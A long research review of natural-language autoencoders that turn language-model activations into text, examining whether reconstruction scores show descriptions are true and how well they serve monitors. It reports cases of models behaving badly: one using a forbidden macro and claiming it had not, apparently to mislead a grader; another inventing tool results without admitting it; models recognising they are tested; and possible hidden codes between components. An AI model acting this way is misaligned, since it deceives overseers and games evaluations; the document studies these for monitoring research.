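Plain copies of the model cannot do this job. The verbaliser writes nonsense at first because it has never been given a vector from a late layer in place of a word. Training therefore begins with a *warm start*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what came next. The verbaliser learned to produce Claude's list from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned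 to produce the activation from the list. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Claude saw only the text, so its lists are guesses about what a model might represent, and the researchers concede that the lists introduce unknown biases.

The next stage, reinforcement learning, needs no more guesses from Claude. It repeats four steps:

1. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation.
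2. The reconstructor turns each one into a vector.
3. Training makes the verbaliser more likely to write the descriptions whose vectors came closest to the original, and less likely to write the others.
4. Training also adjusts the reconstructor to bring its guesses closer.

These steps don't require the descriptions to be readable, so training also penalises the verbaliser when its next-token probabilities drift from those it had just after the warm start, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of steps added about the same amount. Raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 for Gemma 3 27B, an open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

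### Evidence for taking the text at face value

The verbaliser and reconstructor could in principle develop a code, hiding messages in phrases that look innocent to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by altering descriptions before the reconstructor read them. Shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. These changes would have broken a code that relied on exact wording or order. Summarising a description in two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, but a summary also leaves out information. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports similar results for the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. Reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words.

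The rhyme experiment tests whether the words have the right effect on the model. In the description of the line break after "grab it", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into vectors, and they added the difference, Δ, to the model's activation at that one token:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

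where α sets the strength. From a strength of 0.5, Opus 4.6 no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit". Some of the new lines were garbled, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the vector rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did work consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning of rhymes.

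Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the added vector may just have promoted that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus always gave an odd number without the formula and almost always gave an even one with it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the token that closes the formula, and added the resulting vector at that token. Opus became much more likely to give an odd number, and a random vector had less effect. Nothing in the edit names an odd number, so promoting a word cannot easily explain the change. However, Opus's choice depends on details such as the size of the reward, and the effect does not seem to replicate through the model's public interface.

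Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to measure *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Nobody can observe this awareness, so the researchers changed conditions in three ways that should strengthen or weaken it. In each transcript, they took descriptions at 50 random tokens of Opus 4.6's responses. They counted the transcript as showing awareness if an automated grader found it in any of the 50 descriptions.

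- They compared tests with ordinary use. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Opus never mentioned a test in its responses. Among 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, 2 counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- They steered the model with a vector derived from prompts that announced a test. Adding it raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness on all six.
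- They had Claude make the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic. A chemistry exam question, for example, became a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were within noise.

The measure missed some awareness. In a test that gave Opus a chance to blackmail an engineer, it wrote about its suspicions more often than the NLA detected them. Even descriptions of tokens right next to a written suspicion did not mention it. The percentages also don't estimate how strongly the model believes anything. A single description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per description would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts.

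In other cases, researchers found separate evidence for what the descriptions suggested. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian, and the descriptions referred to that language well before the answer began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, and later found examples that paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply. In another test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before using the tool. A method that estimates how much each internal feature influences an output supported this.

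### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld do not dispute these findings. They dispute that the reconstruction score adds anything to them, and their argument runs as follows:

1. The score depends only on how close the rebuilt vector comes to the original.
2. To bring it close, a description only has to pick out the right activation.
3. A description can pick out the right activation and be wrong about what that activation does.
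4. Therefore a high score does not show that a description is right about what the activation does.

A description might claim that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the list of words alone. If so, someone could delete the claim about bad news, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would stay the same. A good score therefore doesn't by itself show that the description is right about what the model is doing.

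Premise 1 is true by definition and premise 3 is hard to deny, so the replies concern premise 2. The steering experiments seem to count against it. Changing "reward" to "penalty" moved the rebuilt vector enough to change the model's answers, so words about what a state does can affect the score. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but answer that such words affect the score only through where they move the vector, and that a false phrase that moved it to the same place would get the same score. The evidence for the word "reward" came from the change in the model's behaviour, which is a separate test.

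Another reply is that when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so the score does seem to favour truth. But the pattern was noisy, and deleting a false claim related to the text's subject hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld argue that one would expect this if the score measured closeness, since true claims about a text are usually the closest to it. They also point out that every deleted claim was about the input text, so the experiment didn't test claims about the model's reasoning.

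Dingeto's results suggest that most specific claims have little effect on reconstruction, whether they are true or false. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from the Qwen NLA's descriptions of web text and replaced each with a false alternative. Reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound because reconstruction is not very sensitive, and a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, the NLA's good score seems to come mostly from capturing the gist of the text. Premise 2 is too strong if it means that claims about a state's role never affect the score. But the argument requires only that a given claim might not affect it, and that seems to be the usual case.

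Šekrst and Geld apply the same reasoning to evaluation awareness. The three manipulations show that something in the model differs between tests and ordinary use, but it need not be a belief that the model is being tested. A state that represented artificial-sounding prompts or the format of a benchmark would have produced the same pattern. Steering does not rule this out, even though it leaves the prompt unchanged, because the vector came from prompts that announced a test and could represent many things associated with tests. The researchers also added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. The result therefore shows that the NLA can report something related to testing when it is present, but is weaker evidence about what the model believed without steering.

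### The same score for true and false words

Denamganaï proves a more general result without assuming anything about which words a reconstructor relies on. Suppose an NLA has a vocabulary of two words, "rabbit" and "mouse", and the model it describes is planning to rhyme with one of them. The verbaliser names the planned word, and the reconstructor turns that word into the right vector. Now suppose the two words are swapped in everything the verbaliser writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before it rebuilds the vector.

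| Planned rhyme | Original description | Description after the swap | Rebuilt vector, both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| rabbit | "rabbit" | "mouse" | rabbit |
| mouse | "mouse" | "rabbit" | mouse |

Both NLAs reconstruct perfectly, but every description after the swap is false.

The proof for a full language is just as short. Write AV for the verbaliser, AR for the reconstructor and ∘ for "applied after". Let σ be any one-to-one relabelling of texts, and σ⁻¹ the relabelling that undoes it. The relabelled verbaliser is σ ∘ AV, and its reconstructor is AR ∘ σ⁻¹. Together they give

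(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV,

because σ⁻¹ cancels σ. Every activation leads to the same rebuilt vector as before, so any score that depends only on the round trip from activation to rebuilt vector stays the same. This is Denamganaï's Proposition 3.8.

Proposition 3.9 concerns a reader, or monitor, M, who uses the descriptions to choose between true and false accounts of the model. Let J_M(AV) be M's success rate with the verbaliser AV, and let M ∘ σ be a monitor who relabels each description before interpreting it as M would. Then

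J_M(σ ∘ AV) = J_{M∘σ}(AV).

When the original verbaliser writes z, the relabelled verbaliser writes σ(z). M receives σ(z) directly, while M ∘ σ receives z and turns it into σ(z), so both interpret the same text and choose the same account. In the two-word example, someone who takes "mouse" to mean mouse is always right about the original descriptions and always wrong about the swapped ones. Even a perfect reconstruction score can't guarantee that a reader will learn anything true.

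Denamganaï notes that the propositions do not rule out a correlation between the two scores among NLAs produced by training. NLA training as a whole favours some relabellings over others, because the warm start teaches the verbaliser to use "rabbit" for rabbits and the penalty discourages it from departing from that usage.

Paraphrasing would not expose this kind of swap. If the reconstructor had learned to map any mention of mice to the rabbit vector, it would do the same with "a small rodent" or the French *souris*. The paraphrase test can rule out codes that depend on particular wording, but not descriptions that are consistently false.

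Steering would expose the swap. Suppose the model is planning to rhyme with "rabbit" and the swapped NLA describes this as "mouse". If a researcher changed "mouse" to "rabbit" in the description, the resulting vector would make the model end the line in "mouse". In the real experiment, when steering worked, the rhyme matched the edited words, so the reconstructor was using those words in roughly their ordinary sense, at least at that token.

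Private conventions arise in practice. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes made from templates, so the truth of every claim was known. In all five runs with standard training, reconstruction came to depend on some false wording. Dingeto then substituted a reconstructor trained without that verbaliser's texts. Such false wording affected reconstruction 53% to 89% of the time with the original reconstructor, but only 8% to 23% of the time with the new one. True claims that had affected reconstruction with the original still affected it with the new one.

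Denamganaï tried a similar substitution on two released NLAs, one for Qwen2.5-7B and one for Gemma 3 12B. Gemma's reconstructor did no worse than Qwen's own when used to check accounts against the descriptions from Qwen's NLA. With the descriptions from Gemma's NLA, Gemma's own reconstructor did better than Qwen's, which suggests that Gemma's NLA has some private conventions. These conventions can't be the main reason both NLAs' descriptions helped so little in telling true accounts from closely matched false ones, because Qwen's NLA had the same problem without them.

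### An NLA that began with false descriptions

The penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its warm start, whether or not the descriptions used there were true. Denamganaï cites an experiment that shows how little the score depends on this. Researchers trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with the usual warm start. For another, they told Claude to make every statement in its descriptions false. Both then went through the same reinforcement learning:

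| Descriptions in the warm start | Final FVE | Claims judged plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

A claim counts as "plausible" here if another language model judged it true of the text that the model had read. The second NLA made about a tenth as many plausible claims as the first, but its FVE was only 0.02 lower. This shows that a trained system can come close to what Proposition 3.8 allows in theory, although, as Denamganaï points out, the second NLA isn't a relabelled version of the first.

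A false description can still be informative. Claude's false statements were usually related to the text, and they almost always quoted the text's last word correctly. A reconstructor can learn which false statements go with which activations, just as a listener can learn from a witness who always swaps "high" and "low". Reinforcement learning did little to correct the falsehoods. The ordinary NLA did not become more truthful with training either, and Lek and colleagues note that its claims became less plausible.

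This result comes from one small model, and even the ordinary NLA made few plausible claims, so the percentages may not carry over to the NLAs for Claude. Still, it shows that a text can rebuild most of an activation without being mostly true. Paraphrasing the descriptions would not have revealed the problem, because a paraphrase of a false statement is also false. Comparing them with the original text does reveal it, but this works only for claims about that text.

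### True information that earns no reward

The score also has the opposite fault, as in Lek and colleagues' example of four directions, where the word "horizontal" was true and informative but earned no credit. The cause is the use of squared distance. Both the activation H and the guess u have length 1, so

‖H − u‖² = 2 − 2 H·u.

Averaging over all the activations that fit a description replaces H with their mean, μ, so the lowest error, 2 − 2‖μ‖, depends only on μ.

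Without a description, the error is 2. Some descriptions that rule out two of the four directions lower it, while others do not:

| Description | Activations that remain | Information | Length of the mean | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "right or up" | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 bit | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| "left or right" | (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 1 bit | 0 | 2 |

Both descriptions are true and equally informative, but training rewards only "right or up". It doesn't reward a verbaliser for reporting that an activation is one of two opposites, even if that would help a reader.

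Lek and colleagues' remedy, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a different task. As well as the description, it receives a copy of the activation blurred with random noise, and it has to work out which part is noise. The blurred copy is

x = aH + bε,

where ε is random noise and a² + b² = 1. The description earns credit for making the noise easier to remove.

In their example, the true activation points right, at (1, 0), and the noise is 0.6 times as strong as the signal. After rescaling, the blurred copy is at (0.55, 0.5), almost as close to up as to right. Without a description, the probabilities are about 51% for right, 44% for up and 5% for left and down combined. The best estimate is their weighted average, (0.48, 0.41), which has a squared error of 0.44. The description "left or right" rules out up, which raises the probability of right to 96%, moves the estimate to (0.91, 0) and reduces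 the error to 0.008.

With very little noise, the reconstructor can recover the activation without the description, and with nothing but noise, the task is the same as ordinary reconstruction. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the errors over a wide range of noise levels, weighted so that the total gives a lower bound on how probable the description makes the activation. In the four-direction example, this reward is higher for "left or right" than for an uninformative description by about log 2, which is the description's 1 bit of information expressed in natural logarithms.

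For three open models, Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful as an ordinary NLA's for answering questions about the source text and the model's response. Compared with after the warm start, false claims were less common or about as common. But Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward still favours predicting the activation over being true to the text. The relabelling proof also applies, because if the verbaliser swaps "left or right" with "up or down" and the reconstructor swaps them back, the noise is just as easy to remove.

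Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding truth directly by adding a short phase after ordinary training, in which a language model rewarded claims it could verify and penalised those it could show to be false. Descriptions became substantially more accurate about the text. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The reward also covers only claims that a judge can check, which excludes most claims about what a model was trying to do.

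### Testing a claim about what a state does

Premise 4, read literally, is false for an NLA, because anyone with the original activation can compare it with the rebuilt vector to see what was preserved. Researchers can check whether aVector preserved a particular fact through the description by measuring both vectors along the direction that represents the fact, but only if they already know that direction. Even then, the measurement does not show that the description expresses the fact in words a reader would understand correctly.

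Based on the rhyme experiment, Šekrst and Geld propose a way to check individual claims. An auditor edits one claim about what a state does and runs the reconstructor on both versions. If the rebuilt vector hardly changes, the score doesn't support the claim, and the auditor marks it unverified. If the vector changes, the auditor steers the model with the difference between the two vectors and checks whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

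For example, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and included a line in its work saying that it had not. NLA descriptions presented this line as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model's output mentioned no grader. If that is right, the model should become less likely to include the line when we edit the description to say that nobody will grade the work, then steer with the difference between the activations rebuilt from the two versions.

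A positive result would still leave two doubts. First, steering can introduce something that wasn't there before. Steering towards "mouse" might change a rhyme even if the original activation contained no plan to use "rabbit", so the result is stronger evidence about the edited description than about the original one. Second, more than one explanation can predict the same change. The model may have meant to deceive a grader, or it may have learned to add such lines wherever a task looked like an exercise. Telling these apart requires further edits for which the two explanations predict different results, such as keeping the grader but telling the model that the grader will see every macro.

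Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes and confirming them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld object that this advice works best where it is least needed. A guess about a rhyme or faulty training data is easy to confirm independently, but there is usually no record of the truth about hidden goals or deliberate deception, except in models that researchers have trained to misbehave. Steering can test such a claim, but only if the claim is specific enough to predict behaviour that competing claims do not.

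## Which claims in the text are true of the model

An NLA's description usually mixes claims about the text the model read with claims about what the model was doing with it. Anyone with the transcript can check the claims about the text, and several groups have counted how many are true. Claims about the model need a different kind of test, such as rerunning the model with part of its prompt changed.

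### Themes, details and repetition

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary documents. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then extracted each checkable claim from the NLA's output, judged whether it was true and rated how specific it was. For a passage about Korean history, a claim might give the theme (records of the Joseon dynasty), name a person (Jungjong) or cite a source. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. Even the false claims were usually related to the passage. For example, one false claim was that a text about Korean historical records referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle of the dynasty that the text did not mention.

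They also compared descriptions of the last ten tokens of each document. A claim about the final token was more likely to be true if it also appeared at earlier tokens, so they trusted recurring themes more than one-off details. This may be partly because themes are less specific than details, which makes them more likely both to recur and to be true. Neighbouring activations also have a lot in common, so a verbaliser could make the same mistake about all of them.

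Relying on repetition can also mean ignoring true claims. When Bazzani and Mossing tested models that were keeping a word secret, descriptions of tokens at the start of the assistant's turn mentioned the word far more often than descriptions of tokens anywhere else. They also gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. In these cases, by contrast, descriptions of any token in the invented passage were about equally likely to hint at the invention, with phrases such as "mock license records". Averaging the activations over a longer stretch therefore made the secret word harder to find, but it made the fabrication easier to find as long as the stretch stayed within the invented passage.

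Where a claim appears can change how we interpret it. In the test with the rigged tool, the descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where Opus 4.6 gave its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that Opus had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. No transcript can confirm that interpretation, and their evidence on themes and repetition covers only claims about the text.

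### Useful descriptions with mostly unsupported claims

Lek and colleagues measure how much a reader can learn from a description separately from how much of it is true. They use a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as three judges that see different material:

- The utility judge sees only the description and answers questions from it. Twelve tasks ask about the source text, such as its topic or tense. Others ask which of ten passages came next, and whether the model went on to answer, refuse or ask for clarification.
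- The source-support judge sees the description and the source text. It splits the description into claims and marks each as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
- The writing judge sees only the description and counts passages that are unclear, inconsistent or repetitive.

Lek and colleagues applied these judges to the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models:

| Model described | Correct on the twelve tasks | Correct continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
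|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

In one of the Qwen examples, the source text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description offered three different real names, all wrong, but a reader could still tell that the text was about somebody's real name. That would be enough to answer a question about the topic or choose a likely continuation.

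Descriptions can also preserve some finer distinctions. Lek and colleagues paired similar source texts that gave different answers to the same question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" give different answers to "Who lent the book?" Without a description, the judge performed at chance. Their results imply that, with the right description, the judge gave the correct answer a typical probability of 60% to 67% after the warm start and 68% to 82% late in training.

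The last column of the table excludes predictions about later text and claims about hidden computation, which cannot be checked against the source. It therefore does not measure how often an NLA is wrong about a model's plans or beliefs. The other columns also need careful interpretation because a language model given the full input would probably do well on tests like these, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out.

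### Whether confabulation grows with training

Lek and colleagues found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it stayed about the same. They measured different things on different models:

| | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Lek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude models | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B |
| Claims counted | Verifiably false | Contradicted or unsupported |
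| Change during training | Roughly flat | Up by as much as 11 percentage points |
| Writing quality | Steadily worse | 0.71 to 1.00 more defects per description |

Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between FVE and a confabulation index, which averages the growth in unsupported claims and the growth in writing defects. Defects grew by a much larger proportion, so most of the rise in the index comes from worse writing, which both groups observed. They disagree about the smaller rise in unsupported claims. This might be because they studied different models, or because one group used a stricter standard, under which a claim can lack support without being provably false. In the experiment with deliberately false warm starts, which Denamganaï cites, the ordinary NLA's share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% by the end, which is consistent with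 Lek and colleagues' result. Neither group found that better reconstruction made descriptions more truthful.

Flow-NLA, which rewards a description for helping to remove noise from an activation, limited the increase. Lek and colleagues compared it with ordinary NLAs that they had trained themselves:

| Model described | Unsupported or contradicted, ordinary NLA | Same, Flow-NLA | Writing defects, ordinary NLA | Same, Flow-NLA |
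|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

Accuracy on the twelve tasks changed by less than one percentage point for each model, so descriptions can lose many of their false details without becoming less useful on these tests. But most of Flow-NLA's claims still lacked support. Lek and colleagues also caution that other differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the drop in false details to the new reward alone.

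### Details from the reader's memory

A verbaliser can also get a theme from the activation and fill in the details from its own memory, which may explain the reference to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. In Li and colleagues' experiment with invented biographies, verbalisers filled in details this way even when the model under study had never learned the biographies.

In an experiment by Li and colleagues, a reader built from the model under study worked much better than one built from a different model. Both read activations from the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B. On six sets of factual questions, the reader built from Ministral 8B and trained on LatentQA answered 0% to 20% correctly, while the one built from Llama answered 30% to 83% correctly. But a reader built from the model under study shares that model's knowledge, so it is harder to tell which of them an answer came from than it would be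 with a reader built from a different model.

### Picking the true account from near-copies

*WorkspaceBench* (2026), an evaluation that Denamganaï discusses, found that nearly every NLA description contained something the surrounding text contradicted, and concluded that claims nobody can check deserve little trust. Denamganaï replies that a description with many false claims might still help someone reject a false account of the model, as long as its true claims are the relevant ones. He tested this with lineups, in which a monitor has to pick out the true account from among false ones.

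For each of about 100 conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts of the topic, the kind of exchange, what the user did and what the assistant did. It then wrote up to eight altered versions of each account with one claim changed, and up to eight with two claims changed. One change replaced a "reality-shifting" adventure with a "time-traveling" one. Denamganaï kept an altered version only if its new words did not appear in the conversation and a judge with the transcript preferred the true account. The monitors then ranked the accounts using the transcript, the activation or the NLA's description of it.

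A monitor can sometimes spot the true account without any evidence, perhaps because all the rivals share an odd edit. Denamganaï therefore ran each monitor again with evidence from the wrong conversation and used that score as a floor. A monitor's gain is the share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the right evidence covers:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor),

where the score is the average share of rivals ranked below the true account. A language model reading the descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations scored 0.615, with a floor of 0.563, so its gain was 0.052/0.437, or 12%.

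The gains of 58% to 74% for identifying Qwen's conversations are on this scale, and a summary of the theme is often enough for that task. Against near-copies of the true account, the gains were much smaller:

| Monitor | Gain with the original true account | Gain after rewording it |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the transcript | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model reading the description | 12.0% | 12.5% |
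| Reconstructor comparing each account with the description | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Linear probe on the activation | 17.3% | 4.9% |

A *linear probe* predicts something from an activation by taking a weighted sum of its numbers, with weights fitted to known examples. This probe predicted a vector that summarised the conversation, and Denamganaï measured how close each account was to that vector. Rewording the true account made the gains of the probe and the reconstructor indistinguishable from zero, so those gains had depended on its wording. Only the language model that read the description kept a small gain. It did better on descriptions of Gemma 3 12B's activations, at about 25% with either wording, but this was still far below what was possible from the transcript.

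The changed claims were fairly easy to spot. A small network that only estimates whether one sentence implies another gained 63% when it read the transcript. But the transcript's result was near-perfect partly because a judge with the same transcript had already removed rival claims that it found acceptable.

Other activation readers did no better. With Gemma, a monitor gained 19% from an activation oracle's text and at most 7% from the logit lens. Denamganaï gave the oracle only a general request to describe the text and used a layer it wasn't trained on, so the oracle wasn't tested at its best.

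It is also unclear where the missing information was lost. Each description covered one activation near the end of a conversation, and the probe recovered little of the detail from that activation either. The activation may have contained little of the detail, or contained it in a form that is hard to extract. Denamganaï's other experiment better separates what is in the activation from what reaches the text.

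### Whether a hint caused the answer

Denamganaï gave Qwen and Gemma multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and had them answer with a single letter. The hint might be a professor's opinion, or a claim to have obtained the answer through unauthorised access. If a model chose the hinted option only when it saw the hint, the hint had caused the answer. For comparison, he made the same hint point to the answer the model had already given without a hint. Both transcripts then contained a hint and a matching answer, so a reader could distinguish them only by checking the model's answer without the hint.

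A monitor had to choose between two accounts of an answer, one in which the hint caused it and one in which the model reached it on its own. Hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the comparison hints usually pointed to the right one. Someone who knew the correct answers could blame every wrong hint and achieve a gain of 57% without knowing anything about the model. Denamganaï also scored the monitors on questions for which every hint was wrong, so this shortcut doesn't work there.

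The activation just before the answer did contain information about whether the hint had caused the answer. Given one case where it had and one where it had not, a linear probe trained on this activation scored the first higher 73% and 72% of the time for Qwen on two sets of questions, and 87% and 76% of the time for Gemma. Chance is 50%. For Qwen, the figure was 84% on questions from one set where the model's own answer was wrong, so knowing the right answers could not have helped.

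Almost none of this information appeared in the descriptions. None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was due. No monitor that used a description or activation had a gain above 8% on any version of the test, and the logit lens and activation oracle did not help either. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples of this distinction, while the verbaliser had no instruction to look for it. Denamganaï also read the descriptions at only one token, which he chose because the probe worked well there, so an NLA might mention the hint at other tokens.

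Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B. They showed it 30 questions with a black square marking the correct option, then one where the square marked a wrong option. They classed Qwen as influenced if it chose the marked option but answered correctly without the mark, and as not influenced if it gave the same wrong answer either way. They collected 438 of each, matched for difficulty, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to judge from the NLA's description of the last square whether Qwen had been influenced. Scores improved early in training but not after the first 100 of 500 steps, and changes to the NLA's design did not help.

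In an earlier version of this test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked only whether the squares marked correct answers. This is a fact about the text, so an NLA could succeed by describing the prompt without revealing anything about why the model gave its answer.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Planted hints are an artificial case. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied the causes of models' behaviour on ordinary prompts. Its system, CHIVE, uses an AI agent that finds an unexpected response, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a function that picks a random number and has two inputs named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the names had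 misled the model.

Such experiments show whether a claim like "renaming the inputs would change whether Gemma makes this mistake" is true. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims were about edits that the agent had thought promising enough to try, so they were not obviously wrong.

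Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In one condition it saw only the transcript. In others it could also use an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of these tools improved its predictions for either Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B. Karvonen and colleagues got the same qualitative result with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro making the predictions. They also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool, but it found no improvement.

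The predictor used the tools' outputs. Sometimes a tool helped, for instance by revealing an association the model had memorised, but at other times it misled the predictor or left out what mattered. The outputs almost always mentioned both the behaviour and the feature that the edit targeted, but hardly ever connected them. Among the claims whose edit changed the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions included a causal link between the two in only 0.6% of cases. Opus had to guess at causes from which ideas appeared near which words, and it could often do that from the transcript alone.

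This test is demanding because a capable predictor can infer a lot from the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues also barred the predictor from editing prompts or activations, since either could have revealed the answer directly. Their result therefore doesn't apply to steering with edited descriptions, where a researcher intervenes and observes the effect. By contrast, the same kinds of tools have helped in audits of models that researchers trained to hide something.

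### What training rewards

Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why useful information might be missing from an NLA's descriptions. The activation may not contain it. It may be there but contribute too little to reconstruction for training to reward it. Or training may reward it, but the NLA hasn't yet learned to report it.

They think the activation may lack information about the influence of hints and about bloggers' ages, since neither longer training nor a better design changed either score. They cite CHIVE as further evidence that activations may contain little information about what a model would do under other conditions. But Denamganaï's probe found the hint's influence in the activations of two models. Both could be right about their own experiments, because he took activations from just before the answer, while they took theirs from the square on the hinted option, when the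 model did not yet have to answer.

In Denamganaï's experiment, a lack of reward is the better explanation. NLA training compares a rebuilt activation with the original, but doesn't test whether the description would help someone reject a false account. The verbaliser is rewarded for mentioning the hint only if that brings the rebuilt activation closer to the original, and describing the topic may do that better. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions of solution methods declined while reconstruction kept improving, which fits the same explanation. But secret words and concepts that they had added to the activations appeared increasingly often for most of training, and more training might still improve those results.

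The limits of English are probably not the cause. In Denamganaï's lineups, a language model could use transcripts to tell the accounts apart, and both the transcripts and the accounts were in English. Any of the descriptions could have included "The hint changed the answer." Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model may be unable to put some of its information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, even when other methods can detect it. This would be a limit of the verbaliser and would apply in any language.

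Changing the reward changes the text, as Bazzani and Mossing showed by rewarding truth for 50 steps. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each description from 1 to 9 against the source text and several possible continuations. Specific, correct claims raised the score most, vague ones added almost nothing, and invented details lowered it most. The descriptions became more accurate, while Opus's rating of their vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The one clear drawback was that the NLAs became less likely to mention concepts that researchers had added to the activations.

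The descriptions became vague when the penalty for false claims applied throughout training. For example, given a notice about a Korean-language event that offered Cornell gift cards, the ordinary NLA produced a description with invented connections to Berkeley and to Loyola in Chicago. The NLA trained with the penalty produced "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which contains no invented universities but would fit many other notices.

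Neither version rewarded true claims about the model's inner state. Denamganaï proposes, but leaves to future work, rewarding an NLA when its description helps a reader pick a true account from similar false ones. Applying this to claims about the model would require true and false accounts of why the model behaved as it did. Rerunning the model without a hint can supply these accounts for one kind of cause, and CHIVE can find and test many other causes for about one or two dollars per investigation.

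## Chains of thought as accounts of the computation they belong to

In the argument from loss, a self-description is something made from an activation. This fits an NLA's description, but a chain of thought is also partly a cause of the answer, because the model reads what it has already written as it continues. The chain of thought can still leave out other causes of the answer.

### Text that the model reads back

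Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 by writing "17 × 20 = 340", then "17 × 4 = 68", and finally "408". The "340" provides a value that later steps need, so if somebody changed it to "350" before the model continued, the model might well answer 418. The "340" doesn't summarise the activation behind it, which contains much else.

It therefore makes little sense to judge a chain of thought by how well somebody could rebuild an activation from it. It is more useful to ask whether the answer depends on the text, and whether the text mentions everything the answer depends on. These questions can have different answers:

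| | The text mentions what mattered | The text leaves something out |
|---|---|---|
| The answer depends on the text | The model multiplies 17 by 24 step by step | The model reasons its way to a diagnosis, but the patient's sex also influences it |
| The answer does not depend on the text | The model already knows a capital city and writes that it remembers it | The model copies a leaked answer and writes a derivation to match |

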